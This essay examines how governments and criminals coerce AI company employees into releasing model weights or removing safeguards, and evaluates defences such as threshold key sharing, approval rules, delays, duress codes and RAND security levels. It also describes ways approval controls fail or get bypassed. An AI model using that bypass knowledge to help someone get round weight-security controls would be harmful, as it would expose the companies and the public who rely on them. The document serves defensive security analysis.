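In September 2021, supporters of Alexei Navalny, a jailed Russian opposition leader, were using an app to recommend candidates who might defeat the ruling party. Apple and Google removed the app from their Russian stores on the day parliamentary voting began. Officials had threatened to imprison Google's employees in Russia, according to a person close to the company quoted in *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (Meyer, 2021). The day before the removal, a senior member of parliament had said publicly that both companies' staff could face criminal charges.

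More details came out the following year. Agents had gone to the Moscow home of a Google executive to demand the app's removal and had made similar threats to a representative of Apple, according to Fox Business' *Russian agents threaten Google, Apple representatives with prison time*, which relies on Washington Post reporting.

The threats to employees probably mattered, because the companies had at first refused to remove the app and gave in after officials made the threats. But the companies may have had other reasons too. Russian courts had banned online references to Navalny's voting scheme, regulators were threatening new fines, and both companies say they follow local law. Nobody outside the companies can say how much the threats to employees influenced the decision.

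It made little difference whether the threatened employees could remove the app themselves, because their employers could. Google's head office had nothing like the time lock on Schelling's bank vault and could remove an app whenever it chose, so the threat only had to reach someone it wanted to protect. A government could likewise pressure an AI company by threatening a sales manager who has no access to its model. Limiting access to the weights therefore protects a company's local staff only if the people at headquarters can't easily hand over the weights either.

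The companies removed the app from their Russian stores, but users in other countries could still see it, and the companies could have restored it later. A government might similarly demand that a company stop its chatbot from answering certain questions within the country. If the government instead demanded a copy of the model's weights, the company could not confine the damage to one country or undo it.

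Companies can avoid this kind of pressure by keeping no staff in a country whose government might threaten them. Russia made that harder in 2021, when it passed a law, known as the "hostage law", that in effect required foreign technology companies to keep employees in Russia if they wanted to do business there. A company deciding whether to open an office should therefore consider what it would do if the government arrested everyone who worked there. The answer may depend on what the government could demand for their release. The risk may be acceptable for a company that sells only advertising in the country, but much less so for one that holds model weights elsewhere, because the government could demand the weights.

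### Executives detained or wanted abroad

Governments, including democratic ones, sometimes target more senior people. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, because he had refused to hand over data from WhatsApp, a messaging service that Facebook owned. He spent 24 hours in jail, according to an article by two Russian journalists for CEPA, an American research centre that studies European policy.

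Governments can also put pressure on people who never visit the country. Russia put Andy Stone, an American employee of Meta, on a wanted list and accused him of extremism and abetting terrorism. Journalists, including one who has been on the list, say a listing allows the security services to monitor a person's communications and track their travel. They note that Russian agencies can still follow some flights abroad, and that certain countries accept Russian extradition requests. Kyrgyzstan detained a Russian activist who was waiting for Germany to decide on his asylum claim, and he was later held in a Moscow jail.

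An executive on such a list can keep working normally at home, but risks arrest on a business trip to, or a change of planes in, a country that cooperates with the government concerned. Companies can reduce the danger by checking routes and legal risks in advance and sending somebody else where necessary. They can also make sure that nobody travels with a device or login that could reach the model's weights. That wouldn't stop an arrest, but it would prevent border officials from getting the weights by demanding a password.

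China, in turn, worries that the United States might detain its AI experts. Each government has reason to protect its experts, and each may see the other's protective measures as proof of bad intentions. As a result, the people who understand frontier AI best might rarely meet their foreign counterparts, which would make it harder for countries to agree on how to control the technology.

### Orders that nobody may mention

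A secret order is hardest on someone who can carry it out alone. Suppose one person owns a small company that runs AI models for its customers, and a court secretly orders her to let investigators read everything the customers type. She can comply, and her customers will never know. She can resist, but she has to pay for lawyers and can't ask the public for support. Or she can close the company to protect future conversations, but then she loses her business and may be penalized for closing it.

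The owner of a frontier laboratory would find it much harder to close the service. Investors, employees and customers would demand an explanation, which the order would forbid the owner to give. Closing the service also wouldn't destroy the model, because the weights would still be on the company's computers, and the government could order someone else to retrieve them.

Larger companies do have the advantage that several people usually have to know about an order before anyone can obey it. A company can send every official demand to a small legal team, even if the person who delivers it demands secrecy. The lawyers can check with the court that the order is real, whereas an engineer who believes the law forbids her to mention it has no way to find out that it is fake. Checking orders also protects against criminals, some of whom already pose as police officers when they attack cryptocurrency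 holders.

A secret government order is much less dangerous if the recipient may consult a lawyer and ask a judge to review it. Investigators sometimes have good reasons not to warn a suspect, but those reasons rarely require hiding the order from the company's own lawyers.

### The American government's dispute with Anthropic

In the best-documented dispute between a government and a frontier AI company, the pressure has fallen mostly on the company. The American government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The Department of War (the Pentagon) also designated Anthropic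 a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

Anthropic challenged the label in court. In August a federal court in California found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it for what it had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The government had made two designations under different laws, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

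The government argued in the appeals case that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The majority accepted this, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The argument has some merit, because a developer can change what its model will refuse to do with each new version. A model that a military relied on might refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. The risk would remain even if everyone at Anthropic were loyal, because a foreign government could coerce or capture one of them and try to influence a model that American forces used.

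But every developer can influence its own models. A competitor that agrees to any lawful use could still change its model later, and its engineers would be just as vulnerable to blackmail. If the government is concerned about this influence, the natural remedy is to require the same safeguards from every supplier, such as outside testing and a fixed version that the developer can't alter alone. Designating only the company that refused the government's terms looks more like a punishment for refusing.

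Removing a developer's limits also shifts the risk of coercion toward officials, because a coercer has more reason to target them if a model will do anything they ask. Anthropic's restrictions were a second obstacle for a coercer, although they depended on an unelected private company. People who think elected governments should decide how to use weapons have good reason to dislike that arrangement, even if they dislike the way the government fought it.

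The dispute could also affect individual employees. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company warned investors that its views might lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic has a legal incentive to list everything that might go wrong, so the list doesn't show that any of this has happened because of the dispute. Visa decisions are the most worrying item, because an engineer could personally lose the right to live in the country, and the company couldn't prevent that by paying a fine.

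The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), so this inquiry looks more like ordinary regulation than the supply-chain designation does.

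### How to tell regulation from coercion

Three questions help to separate lawful regulation from coercion by a government:

1. Does a published law, in force before the demand, allow it?
2. Can the target challenge the demand in a court that is free to rule against the government?
3. If the company refuses, does the penalty fall on the company, or on its employees and their families?

The third question is meant to identify cases where a government detains one person to change what another person or a company does. It is not meant to cover punishing an executive who has personally broken the law, which a government can legitimately do.

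| Case | Published law? | Independent court? | Who bears the pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus | Yes, investment rules | Doubtful | The companies |
| Exit bans on the Manus founders | Less clear before September 2026 | Doubtful | The founders |
| Travel approval for Chinese AI staff | No clear public rule | No | Staff, and later their families |
| China's September exit rules | Yes | Doubtful, since reasons may be secret | The person accused |
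| Russian threats over the voting app | Yes | No | Local employees |
| American designation of Anthropic | Yes | Yes | The company |

Extending China's travel controls to spouses and children is the clearest failure. It restricts people because of a relative's job, and they can't end the restriction by obeying the law because they haven't broken it. The government may only want to keep technology at home, but these families would have good reason to fear what might happen if the engineer displeased an official.

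The Manus case is harder to judge because it involved both an order to undo the sale and exit bans on the founders. Many governments review foreign purchases of sensitive technology, and an order to undo one is a demand on companies. The exit bans placed the burden of the dispute on two individuals. Someone could think Beijing was entitled to block the sale and still object to it keeping the founders in the country while it did so.

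Russia shows why a published law isn't enough. The Kremlin's spokesman could truthfully call the voting app illegal because Russian courts had banned references to the scheme. Those courts had also declared Navalny's organisations extremist, and a company could hardly expect them to protect it. Officials then threatened employees with prison for a decision that their head office controlled. The Brazilian arrest also targeted an employee for a head-office decision, but it was far less serious because it lasted a day and took place in a country where courts can rule against the police.

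The American designation passes the three-question test on paper, yet a court found that one version of it was retaliation. The test can miss a government that uses a proper law against the right target for a bad reason. A useful fourth question is whether the government would treat a more agreeable competitor the same way. In Anthropic's case the evidence suggests it would not, since the problem the government described exists at every developer. The courts remain divided, though. A company that can argue its case publicly before judges while its staff remain free is also in a much better position than the Manus founders were.

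If the answers show that a demand passes, the company should have its lawyers handle it and either comply or appeal. If officials have detained an employee, or are stopping the employee's family from leaving the country, the company should treat any unusual request from that person as possibly coerced and assume that officials may be listening.

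## Requiring several people to approve an action

A coercer who controls one person gains little if that person can't act alone. Under *two-party control*, nobody can complete a sensitive action without a second person. *Threshold approval* extends this to larger groups by requiring consent from at least k of n named people, written k-of-n. Under a 3-of-5 rule for copying a model's weights, any three of the five people can approve a copy, but two can't.

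A company can enforce such a rule with software that waits for enough approvals before it opens the file containing the model's weights. The rule is then only as strong as the software and the people who maintain it. The company can also encrypt the weights and divide the key among several people, so that none of them has a usable key to hand over. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for protecting models against the most capable states, accepts either method.

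### Dividing a key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known way of dividing a key. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point. The key is the height at which the line starts, and each holder gets the line's height at a different point further along.

Suppose the key is a number from 0 to 10, here 7, and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, for a line that starts at 7. It counts as if on a clock numbered 0 to 10, so 0 follows 10. The first step along the line gives 7 + 3 = 10, which goes to Ana. The second gives 13, or 2 on this clock, which goes to Ben. The third gives 5, which goes to Chen. The computer then erases the key and the slope.

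If Ana and Ben meet, they can count three hours on the clock from 10 to 2, so the slope is 3. Subtracting 3 from Ana's 10 gives 7, which is the key. Any other pair can also recover the key.

On her own, Ana knows only that the key plus the slope comes to 10. If the key were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9; and so on. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the computer was equally likely to pick any slope, so Ana's number doesn't rule out any key. A coercer who forces Ana to reveal her number learns nothing about the key, no matter how powerful his computers are.

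For a rule that needs three people, the computer uses a curve that takes at least three points to determine. For a rule that needs k people, it uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, with k − 1 random coefficients. Real keys are far too large to guess.

The key is vulnerable once the holders combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy it. A model in use is even harder to protect, because the chips that run it need the weights in readable form. Dividing a key therefore protects a stored copy of the model much better than a running one.

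### How much protection a threshold gives

Suppose an outsider has a chance p of controlling any particular holder when a decision comes up, and that controlling one makes it no easier to control another. The chance that he controls at least k of the n holders is

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for every i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. With a 2-of-3 rule and a p of 5 per cent, the chance that he controls exactly two people is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125 per cent. The chance that he controls all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. Together they come to about 0.73 per cent.

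Holders can also block an action the company needs, because someone is threatening them or because they are ill or out of reach. The table uses the same made-up figure of 5 per cent for both dangers.

| Rule | Outsider controls enough holders to approve | Too few holders are left to approve |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
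| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Under a 5-of-5 rule, an outsider would almost never control all five holders, but a single coerced or missing holder can block every action, and the chance of having at least one such holder is 22.6 per cent. A company blocked that often would soon look for a way round its own rule. Outside control and blocked actions are both far less likely under a 3-of-5 rule than with a single holder.

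The benefit shrinks if the holders are easy to coerce. A coercer who threatens all five, with a 30 per cent chance of success with each, would get the three approvals he needs 16 per cent of the time. If his chance with each were 50 per cent, he would succeed half the time, and the company would be no safer than with one holder.

But those figures hold only if the people who refuse stay silent. If anyone who refuses warns the others, and the warning stops the approval, the coercer has to choose three people and succeed with all of them. If he has a 30 per cent chance with each person, his overall chance falls to 2.7 per cent. Giving approvers a quick way to raise the alarm may therefore matter as much as adding more approvers.

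Estimating p reliably would require knowing how many people have comparable access, how many of them faced threats or bribery attempts in a given period, and how many gave in, including cases that nobody reported. No such data exists for AI companies, and the counts of wrench attacks and spies include only cases that came to light. The formula is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how often one will fail.

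### When one event reaches several holders

The assumption that the holders are independent is often wrong. A *common-cause failure* is one event that compromises several safeguards or people at once. The robbers of the Northern Bank overcame a two-person rule by taking control of two households on the same night. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives a larger example. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country, where they held resisting employees at gunpoint.

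Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that one state decides to take control of every holder within its reach. The table shows how this affects a 3-of-5 rule if each holder beyond the state's reach still has a separate 5 per cent chance of being under someone's control, and everyone in that group wants the same thing.

| Holders within the state's reach | Chance that outsiders can approve |
|---|---|
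| None | 0.12% |
| One | 0.13% |
| Two | 0.26% |
| Three, four or five | 1.1% |

If all five holders live in that state, the risk is nearly ten times what the simple formula gives, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the single common cause. Adding more holders in the same country would hardly help. Moving three of the five abroad cuts the risk by about three-quarters, because the state can then reach only two and needs at least one more. The company should therefore keep the number of approvers within any one government's reach below k.

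Living abroad doesn't protect approvers who travel to a country whose government might coerce them. China used exit bans to stop founders based in Singapore from leaving. Spreading approvers across more countries also exposes them to more governments. If two holders lived in one such state and two in another, each with its own 1 per cent chance, the risk would rise to about 0.4 per cent.

Foreign approvers can also lose their access. The American directive that restricted foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's Fable 5 model applied to the company's own employees. If a similar order removed two foreign approvers from a 3-of-5 rule, all three remaining approvers would have to agree, and the chance that a coerced or missing person blocked approval would be about 14 per cent. Giving foreign approvers only a share of the key and no access to the model might help, though a government could still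 object.

Besides a government, five approvers may share a boss, login software or an annual retreat, so one event could compromise several of them. A company could look for such links by asking which single event would give an outsider three approvals, and then change whichever link is easiest to break.

### Easy to stop, hard to start

The right threshold depends on which mistake would cost more. Suppose that releasing a model's weights under coercion would do $10 billion of harm, while blocking a proper release would cost $10 million. For pausing a dangerous system, suppose instead that failing to pause would cost $10 billion, while an unnecessary pause would cost $10 million. Multiplying the chance of each mistake by its cost, with the same 5 per cent as before, gives these expected losses per decision.

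| Rule | Releasing weights | Pausing a system |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | $2,262m | $2.3m |
| 2-of-5 | $226m | $0.5m |
| 3-of-5 | $11.6m | $11.6m |
| 4-of-5 | $0.5m | $226m |
| 5-of-5 | $2.3m | $2,262m |

In this example, the best rules require four of five people to approve releasing weights and two of five to approve pausing. A company that used the same rule for both would do badly at one of them. Removing a model's safeguards should require as many approvals as releasing weights, at least where the coercer could obtain dangerous instructions before anyone restored the safeguards.

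These figures leave out the time needed to find a second person. If a model is already attacking somebody's computers, a delay of a few minutes could easily cost more than the $1.8 million difference between the first two rows. In its standard catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, the American government tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety depends on an immediate response. There is a good case for letting one person pause a system immediately and requiring several to restart it.

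That power also makes the people who hold it targets. An extortionist might demand money not to shut down a service, a competitor might want it offline during an important week, and a state might want to disable a model that another country's hospitals or cyber defenders relied on. Each would need to control only one of the people who could pause the system. With five such people, the chance that an outsider controls at least one is 22.6 per cent under the made-up figures.

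A company can limit the harm from a coerced pause without slowing an honest one. One person's pause could cover only a single model or service and end after a few hours unless a second person confirmed it. The first person would then need a colleague's consent to pause it again, so a coercer couldn't keep the service down by controlling one employee. Customers who can't tolerate any interruption would need a backup, which they should have anyway because systems also fail by accident.

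The company also has to define a pause carefully. Deleting the weights stops a model, but nobody can undo it if there is no other copy, so deletion should need several approvals. Switching off a filter or a monitoring system gives a coercer more freedom, so the company should treat it as removing a safeguard rather than as a pause.

### Missiles, the internet's root key and cryptocurrency

The United States applies a two-person rule to its nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and launching a land-based missile takes two officers who turn their keys at the same moment. Yet the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, without agreement from Congress, the cabinet or the military. The officers use codes to check that an order is genuine, but a president could give a genuine order because somebody was threatening their family. The officers are supposed to refuse an illegal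 order, though they would have very little time to judge it.

The usual argument for giving a president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is speed. Enemy missiles could arrive within half an hour, and a president who had to assemble a committee might lose the chance to respond. No AI company needs to release its weights that quickly, so it has no such reason to leave the decision to one person. But one person can easily end up deciding anyway, for example if two engineers must approve every copy of the weights and both do whatever the chief executive says.

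A closer model for AI companies is the key that protects the root of the domain-name system, the top level of the internet's address book. Computers use this key to check that the addresses they receive are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites. It normally uses the key about four times a year, in a ceremony that follows a published script and that anyone can watch online. Each site has seven trusted volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three of them must take part. Another seven people hold what ICANN would need to restore a backup, and any five of them are enough.

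The volunteers come from many countries, so no single employer or government can easily command all of them, but both sites are in the United States. The ceremony also brings several holders to a known building on an announced date. This makes them easier to threaten together, although a public broadcast would make the threat hard to hide. An AI company could also use outside holders and a script, but let people approve from different places.

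The root key's system also shows how actions get blocked in practice. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by several days. That April the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling, so some of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched remotely. The staff prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. The response was sensible and open, but for one day ICANN's employees had physical possession of keys that outsiders were supposed to hold.

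People who store cryptocurrency face the same trade-off, because measures that keep out thieves can also lock out the owner. Many use *multi-signature* custody, in which several keys must each sign a transfer, so nobody has to assemble a whole key on one computer. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (Swambo, 2022) proposes a vault that delays each withdrawal so that the owner or an automated server can reject it. This makes money easier to hold back than to move, much like a rule that lets one person stop a release that several have approved.

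Swambo's vault also guards against people changing the rule later. Its users sign the permitted transfers in advance, then destroy the key that could have authorised any other transfer. If they destroy every copy, nobody can be forced to use it. An AI company would find this harder to imitate, because it can't list in advance everything it will need to do with a model.

Holders lose keys, leave the company and die, so any threshold system needs a plan for replacing both keys and holders. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on recovering cryptographic keys and found that measures to prevent lockout also open new routes to abuse. If a company requires three of five people to use a key but lets two administrators together restore it from a backup, a coercer will target the administrators, and the company effectively has a 2-of-2 rule. The review also found little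 research on how people use recovery systems under stress, as a coerced holder would.

### What RAND's security levels ask for

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights, which AI companies and governments now use as a common scale. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Measures that bear on approval |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limited access to weights, with a log |
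| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Physical security keys; records of every sensitive action |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Several approvers to copy weights; at least two for sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | A delay for review; integrity tests for staff; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; no way to recover a lost key |

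RAND's approval rules become demanding at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must consent to each full copy of the weights. Nobody keeps permanent access, and the software must prevent anyone from bypassing the rule that two people approve changes to sensitive code. RAND would also allow at most 20 people to make copies.

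That limit matters because a rule that accepts any second person gets weaker as the group grows. If any two of 20 people could approve a copy, and an outsider had a 5 per cent chance of controlling each person, he would control at least two of them about 26 per cent of the time. If any one of the 20 could act alone, the figure would be 64 per cent. Requiring two people greatly reduces the risk, but with a group that large it is still worse than having one trusted holder. Also requiring a particular executive, as RAND does, reduces the risk sharply because the outsider can't just pick the two weakest people.

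The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far to restrict access to model weights. Some said the weights couldn't be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. RAND intended its security levels as a rough guide, not a formal standard, so a company that says it is "at SL3" is giving its own assessment.

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to adopt it by 2028 or 2029. Under their draft, two people must authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and for anything involving the weights at least one must come from the most heavily vetted group. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms where the company handles those models. The draft repeats official advice to rotate approvers so that they have less chance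 to conspire. Rotation also makes it harder for a coercer to know whom to threaten, but it gives more people the power to approve actions at some point in the year.

No approval rule covers everything worth stealing. RAND points out in a later report that the ideas behind a model exist in documents, conversations and people's heads, so a kidnapped researcher can explain a training method without anyone else's approval.

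### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic has argued that two-party control is "necessary" for advanced AI and should apply to every system that a company uses to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model. Under a non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) includes in its policy history, its employees would lose permanent high-level access to the weights. To get temporary access, they would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and obtain a colleague's approval. According to Anthropic's announcement, two-party authorisation for access to weights was in place by May 2025, along with more than 100 other controls.

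That same month the company narrowed the range of threats its security standard was meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and under a state's control, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The second approver might well stop some of these people anyway.

Anthropic describes review and record-keeping for changes to training. According to its October 2026 roadmap, it tried checking a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against the principles it publishes for Claude, but stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping is reasonable if the only concern is honest mistakes. But if an employee might be coerced, occasional random checks can still be worth doing even when they find nothing, because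 the coercer can't be sure that the change will escape them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends two protections for all developers once AI can automate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. The first is security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, and the second is controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the company's rules on using its models. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations by itself, arguing that a careful developer that slowed down alone could fall behind less careful ones. It has made some separate commitments that apply if competitors do the same. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company used to present such measures as conditions for continuing development, but that it has not lowered any protections already in place.

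The argument about competitors is fairly strong when applied to SL4, which would slow a company's researchers. It is much weaker when applied to a rule that the chief executive can't act alone to copy the weights or remove safeguards. The drawbacks of such a rule are small, and it makes the chief executive less useful to a coercer whatever other companies do.

### Who checks that the rule works

Almost everything in the previous few paragraphs is a company's description of itself. Anthropic has sensibly removed some details of its two-party controls from its public risk report, because attackers read such reports too. But as a result, outsiders can't tell how many people can act as the second approver, or whether a senior executive can suspend the rule.

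Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that firms complied less when the body in charge, the requirements, the checks or the penalties were weak. Of these, AI companies' voluntary promises mainly supply the requirements. Among the four approaches they compare, they expect a government regulator with powers of inspection to achieve the most security but also burden companies the most, and self-regulation to achieve the least security.

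In Gekker and colleagues' agenda, an expert panel ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among the field's priorities, which suggests that good methods are still missing. Three of the agenda's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells such audits. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get, and plans to publish a policy proposal on such arrangements by 15 December 2026. Embedded evaluators could help if they examine who can approve which actions as well as how the models behave.

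With the board's permission, an auditor could test the rule by asking a single administrator to copy a harmless file that the company protects in the same way as the weights, to see whether the system allows it. The auditor could then ask an executive to try to have the rule lifted. The auditor could also check the records of past requests. If approvers had agreed to every one of several thousand, usually within seconds, the second signature would provide very little protection.

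Inspection creates a risk because a coercer could use a list of approvers to find targets. Inspectors can check that the approvers exist, work in different places and answer to different people without keeping a record of their names. This precaution matters most when the inspectors work for a government that might later want to pressure the company.

### How approval rules fail

A second approver adds no protection if he always agrees with the first. Suppose an outsider has a 5 per cent chance of controlling a manager, and her subordinate approves nine out of ten of her requests without question. The chance of an improper approval is then about 4.5 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if the two decided independently and the outsider had the same 5 per cent chance of controlling each. The subordinate may approve her requests because he depends on pay that she decides, not because he is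 careless.

The remedy is to choose approvers whose jobs don't depend on the person asking. RAND's requirement for a senior executive helps when an engineer makes the request, but it can do harm when the executive makes it. In that case at least one approver should come from outside the executive's chain of command, and might have to come from outside the company. The company should also protect people who refuse, even if the request turns out to have been legitimate.

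Other approvers stop reading carefully after hundreds of proper requests, much as Anthropic's staff seemed to when they reviewed commands from its coding agent. A company can test approvers with planted requests that they ought to reject. Sending them fewer requests would do more good, and an approver who gets one a month has time to telephone the person who made it. At SL3, RAND recommends that researchers work with the weights through restricted software that never lets them read the whole file, so they would rarely need to ask for a copy.

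A coercer can also get round the rule by telling his victim to claim an emergency, because engineers often build a bypass so that they can repair a broken service at night. A complete ban on bypasses might leave customers without a service for hours. The company could instead allow emergency powers that only stop a system or restore an earlier approved version, since neither would give a coercer the weights or a model without safeguards.

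An administrator who can edit the list of approvers can satisfy the rule alone, for example by creating two new accounts and adding both to the list. Changing the rule, the list or the software that enforces them should therefore require at least as many approvals as the protected action. The same limit should apply to chief executives, but they can also replace the approvers one at a time with people who will agree. That is much slower, and a board that has to consent to each replacement has a chance to notice.

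If a coercer controls enough approvers, the rule gives no protection, and the company has to rely on limits that no approval can lift. Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, to prevent theft even when other defences fail. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, 50 researchers working together would need more than three years to remove a 2-terabyte model. RAND warns that a thief might need only a tenth of the data, or even less, to get something useful. Removing a tenth would take about four months. Even a state would find it very difficult to keep 50 people under threat for that long without anyone noticing.

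## Delays, distress signals and rules that cancel a hostage's authority

If inmates in an American federal prison capture the warden and force him to order a gate opened, the officer at the gate must ignore the order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Hostage Situation Management* (1996) states, "Captive staff have no authority and their directives shall be disregarded." According to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Hostage Situation Management* (1996), the rule applies to captives "regardless of their positions of authority" because the Bureau considers all captive staff to be under duress.

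A rule that cancels a hostage's authority protects a prison because capturing the warden no longer gives anyone the power to open the gate. It also protects the warden. He can repeat whatever his captors tell him to say without letting anybody out, so he doesn't have to choose between his safety and his duty. His captors have no reason to hurt him to get an order that nobody will follow.

Staff and potential captors both need to know the rule in advance. Otherwise an officer would have to decide on the spot whether to defy the warden, perhaps while listening to him plead. Captors who didn't know the rule might hurt the warden to make him sound more convincing, and if the prison explained it only then, they might think it was a bluff.

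The regulation also assigns talks with the captors to trained negotiators who can't decide anything, and the warden normally stays out of them. Nobody may offer the captors release, weapons, immunity from prosecution or an exchange of hostages. Captors therefore gain little by frightening or charming a negotiator. An AI company could similarly ensure that whoever takes a kidnapper's call has no power to release a model's weights.

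A rule that cancels a hostage's authority does not stop captors from using him to put pressure on his colleagues, as the gang that seized Ledger's co-founder did. The rule also works only if people know who is captive. That is usually obvious in a prison siege, but a chief executive phoning from home with a gunman in the room may sound normal. An AI company would need a way to find out, and a way to delay dangerous orders until it did.

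### Delays and the people who watch them

A bank's time lock keeps the vault shut until a set hour, even if someone enters the right combination. Other safes open ten or fifteen minutes after someone enters the code, which forces a robber to wait while customers and police may be on their way. Some cryptocurrency services delay withdrawals for the same reason. CertiK recommends such delays and limits on how much a person can move at once, because attackers try to rush their victims and keep them from consulting anybody.

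A delay lowers a coercer's expected gain only if it gives the victim a chance to get free and cancel the request, or gives someone else a chance to notice and cancel it. Suppose an AI company holds every request to copy model weights for 24 hours. A gang that can hold an administrator only overnight will fail, because she can cancel the request in the morning, unless the gang still holds someone she loves. The kidnappers in Malaysia held their victim for four days, so a 24-hour delay would work against them only if someone else cancelled the request.

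Suppose the company alerts one colleague, who has a 60 per cent chance of reading the alert in time and then a 50 per cent chance of realising that something is wrong. The delay would stop 30 per cent of the requests that the victim can't cancel herself. Three such colleagues, acting independently, would stop about 66 per cent. If nobody reads the alerts, the delay only makes the gang wait a day.

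The colleague must also be able to cancel the request without the victim's agreement. CertiK recommends emergency freezes that don't rely on the victim alone, since a gang could otherwise force them to overrule it. For the same reason, a colleague who phones the victim and hears that everything is fine should not treat this as proof.

Longer delays can prolong a hostage's captivity, as the Sardinian kidnappings suggest, and employees who have to wait a week to do honest work will look for shortcuts. Delays are best suited to actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as copying or publishing weights.

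### Warning others while a coercer watches

A *duress signal* is a code or act that looks like compliance but warns others that the person is under threat. Many home alarms accept a second code that appears to switch the alarm off but silently calls for help. Clark and Hengartner analyse such codes in *Panic Passwords* (2008). They assume that the attacker knows how the system works and can watch the victim type. They also assume he can force her to log in repeatedly, or to write down all her codes so that he can choose one himself.

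Having both a normal code and a duress code that sets off the alarm works fairly well against a burglar who can't let the alarm go off even once. If he makes the victim enter both codes, the alarm will go off. His best option is to make her write both down and then pick one at random himself, which gives him a 50 per cent chance of avoiding the alarm.

Duress codes, which look like real login codes but secretly signal distress, work badly against a kidnapper who needs only one genuine login. If the victim has one real code and one false one, the kidnapper can make him use both. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone uses two different codes within a set period. The lock has to work the same way whichever code comes first, or it would reveal which one was false. The kidnapper then has to guess which code is real, and if the victim has four false codes and one real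 one, his chance is one in five. But a temporary lock won't stop a kidnapper who can wait for it to end.

A victim facing a patient coercer needs more false codes than he can make her use up. In one of Clark and Hengartner's schemes, the real password is a set of five dictionary words, and any other five dictionary words raise a silent alarm. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows almost 10²² combinations. A typing error would usually produce a non-word, which would bring up an ordinary error message instead of setting off the alarm. Clark and Hengartner didn't test this on users, but they called for user studies.

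A coercer who can examine what he receives is harder to fool. If a false code opened a weaker decoy model, he could demand another code and compare the two models. An AI company would do better to show him the same thing whether the code is real or false. If the system tells everybody who asks for the weights to wait 24 hours, it can give a coerced employee the same message while alerting the security team.

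False alarms are a serious problem for any distress signal. In 2009 the US Congress asked for a study of ways to call the police from a cash machine during a robbery. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that no cash machine had ever used a panic code and that very few had alarm buttons. In the early 1990s Wells Fargo tried alarm buttons on several machines in Oakland, California. They produced 500 alarms in less than six months, all of them false, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons. The manufacturer later changed the button so that it worked only after someone inserted a bank card, and said that this greatly reduced false alarms.

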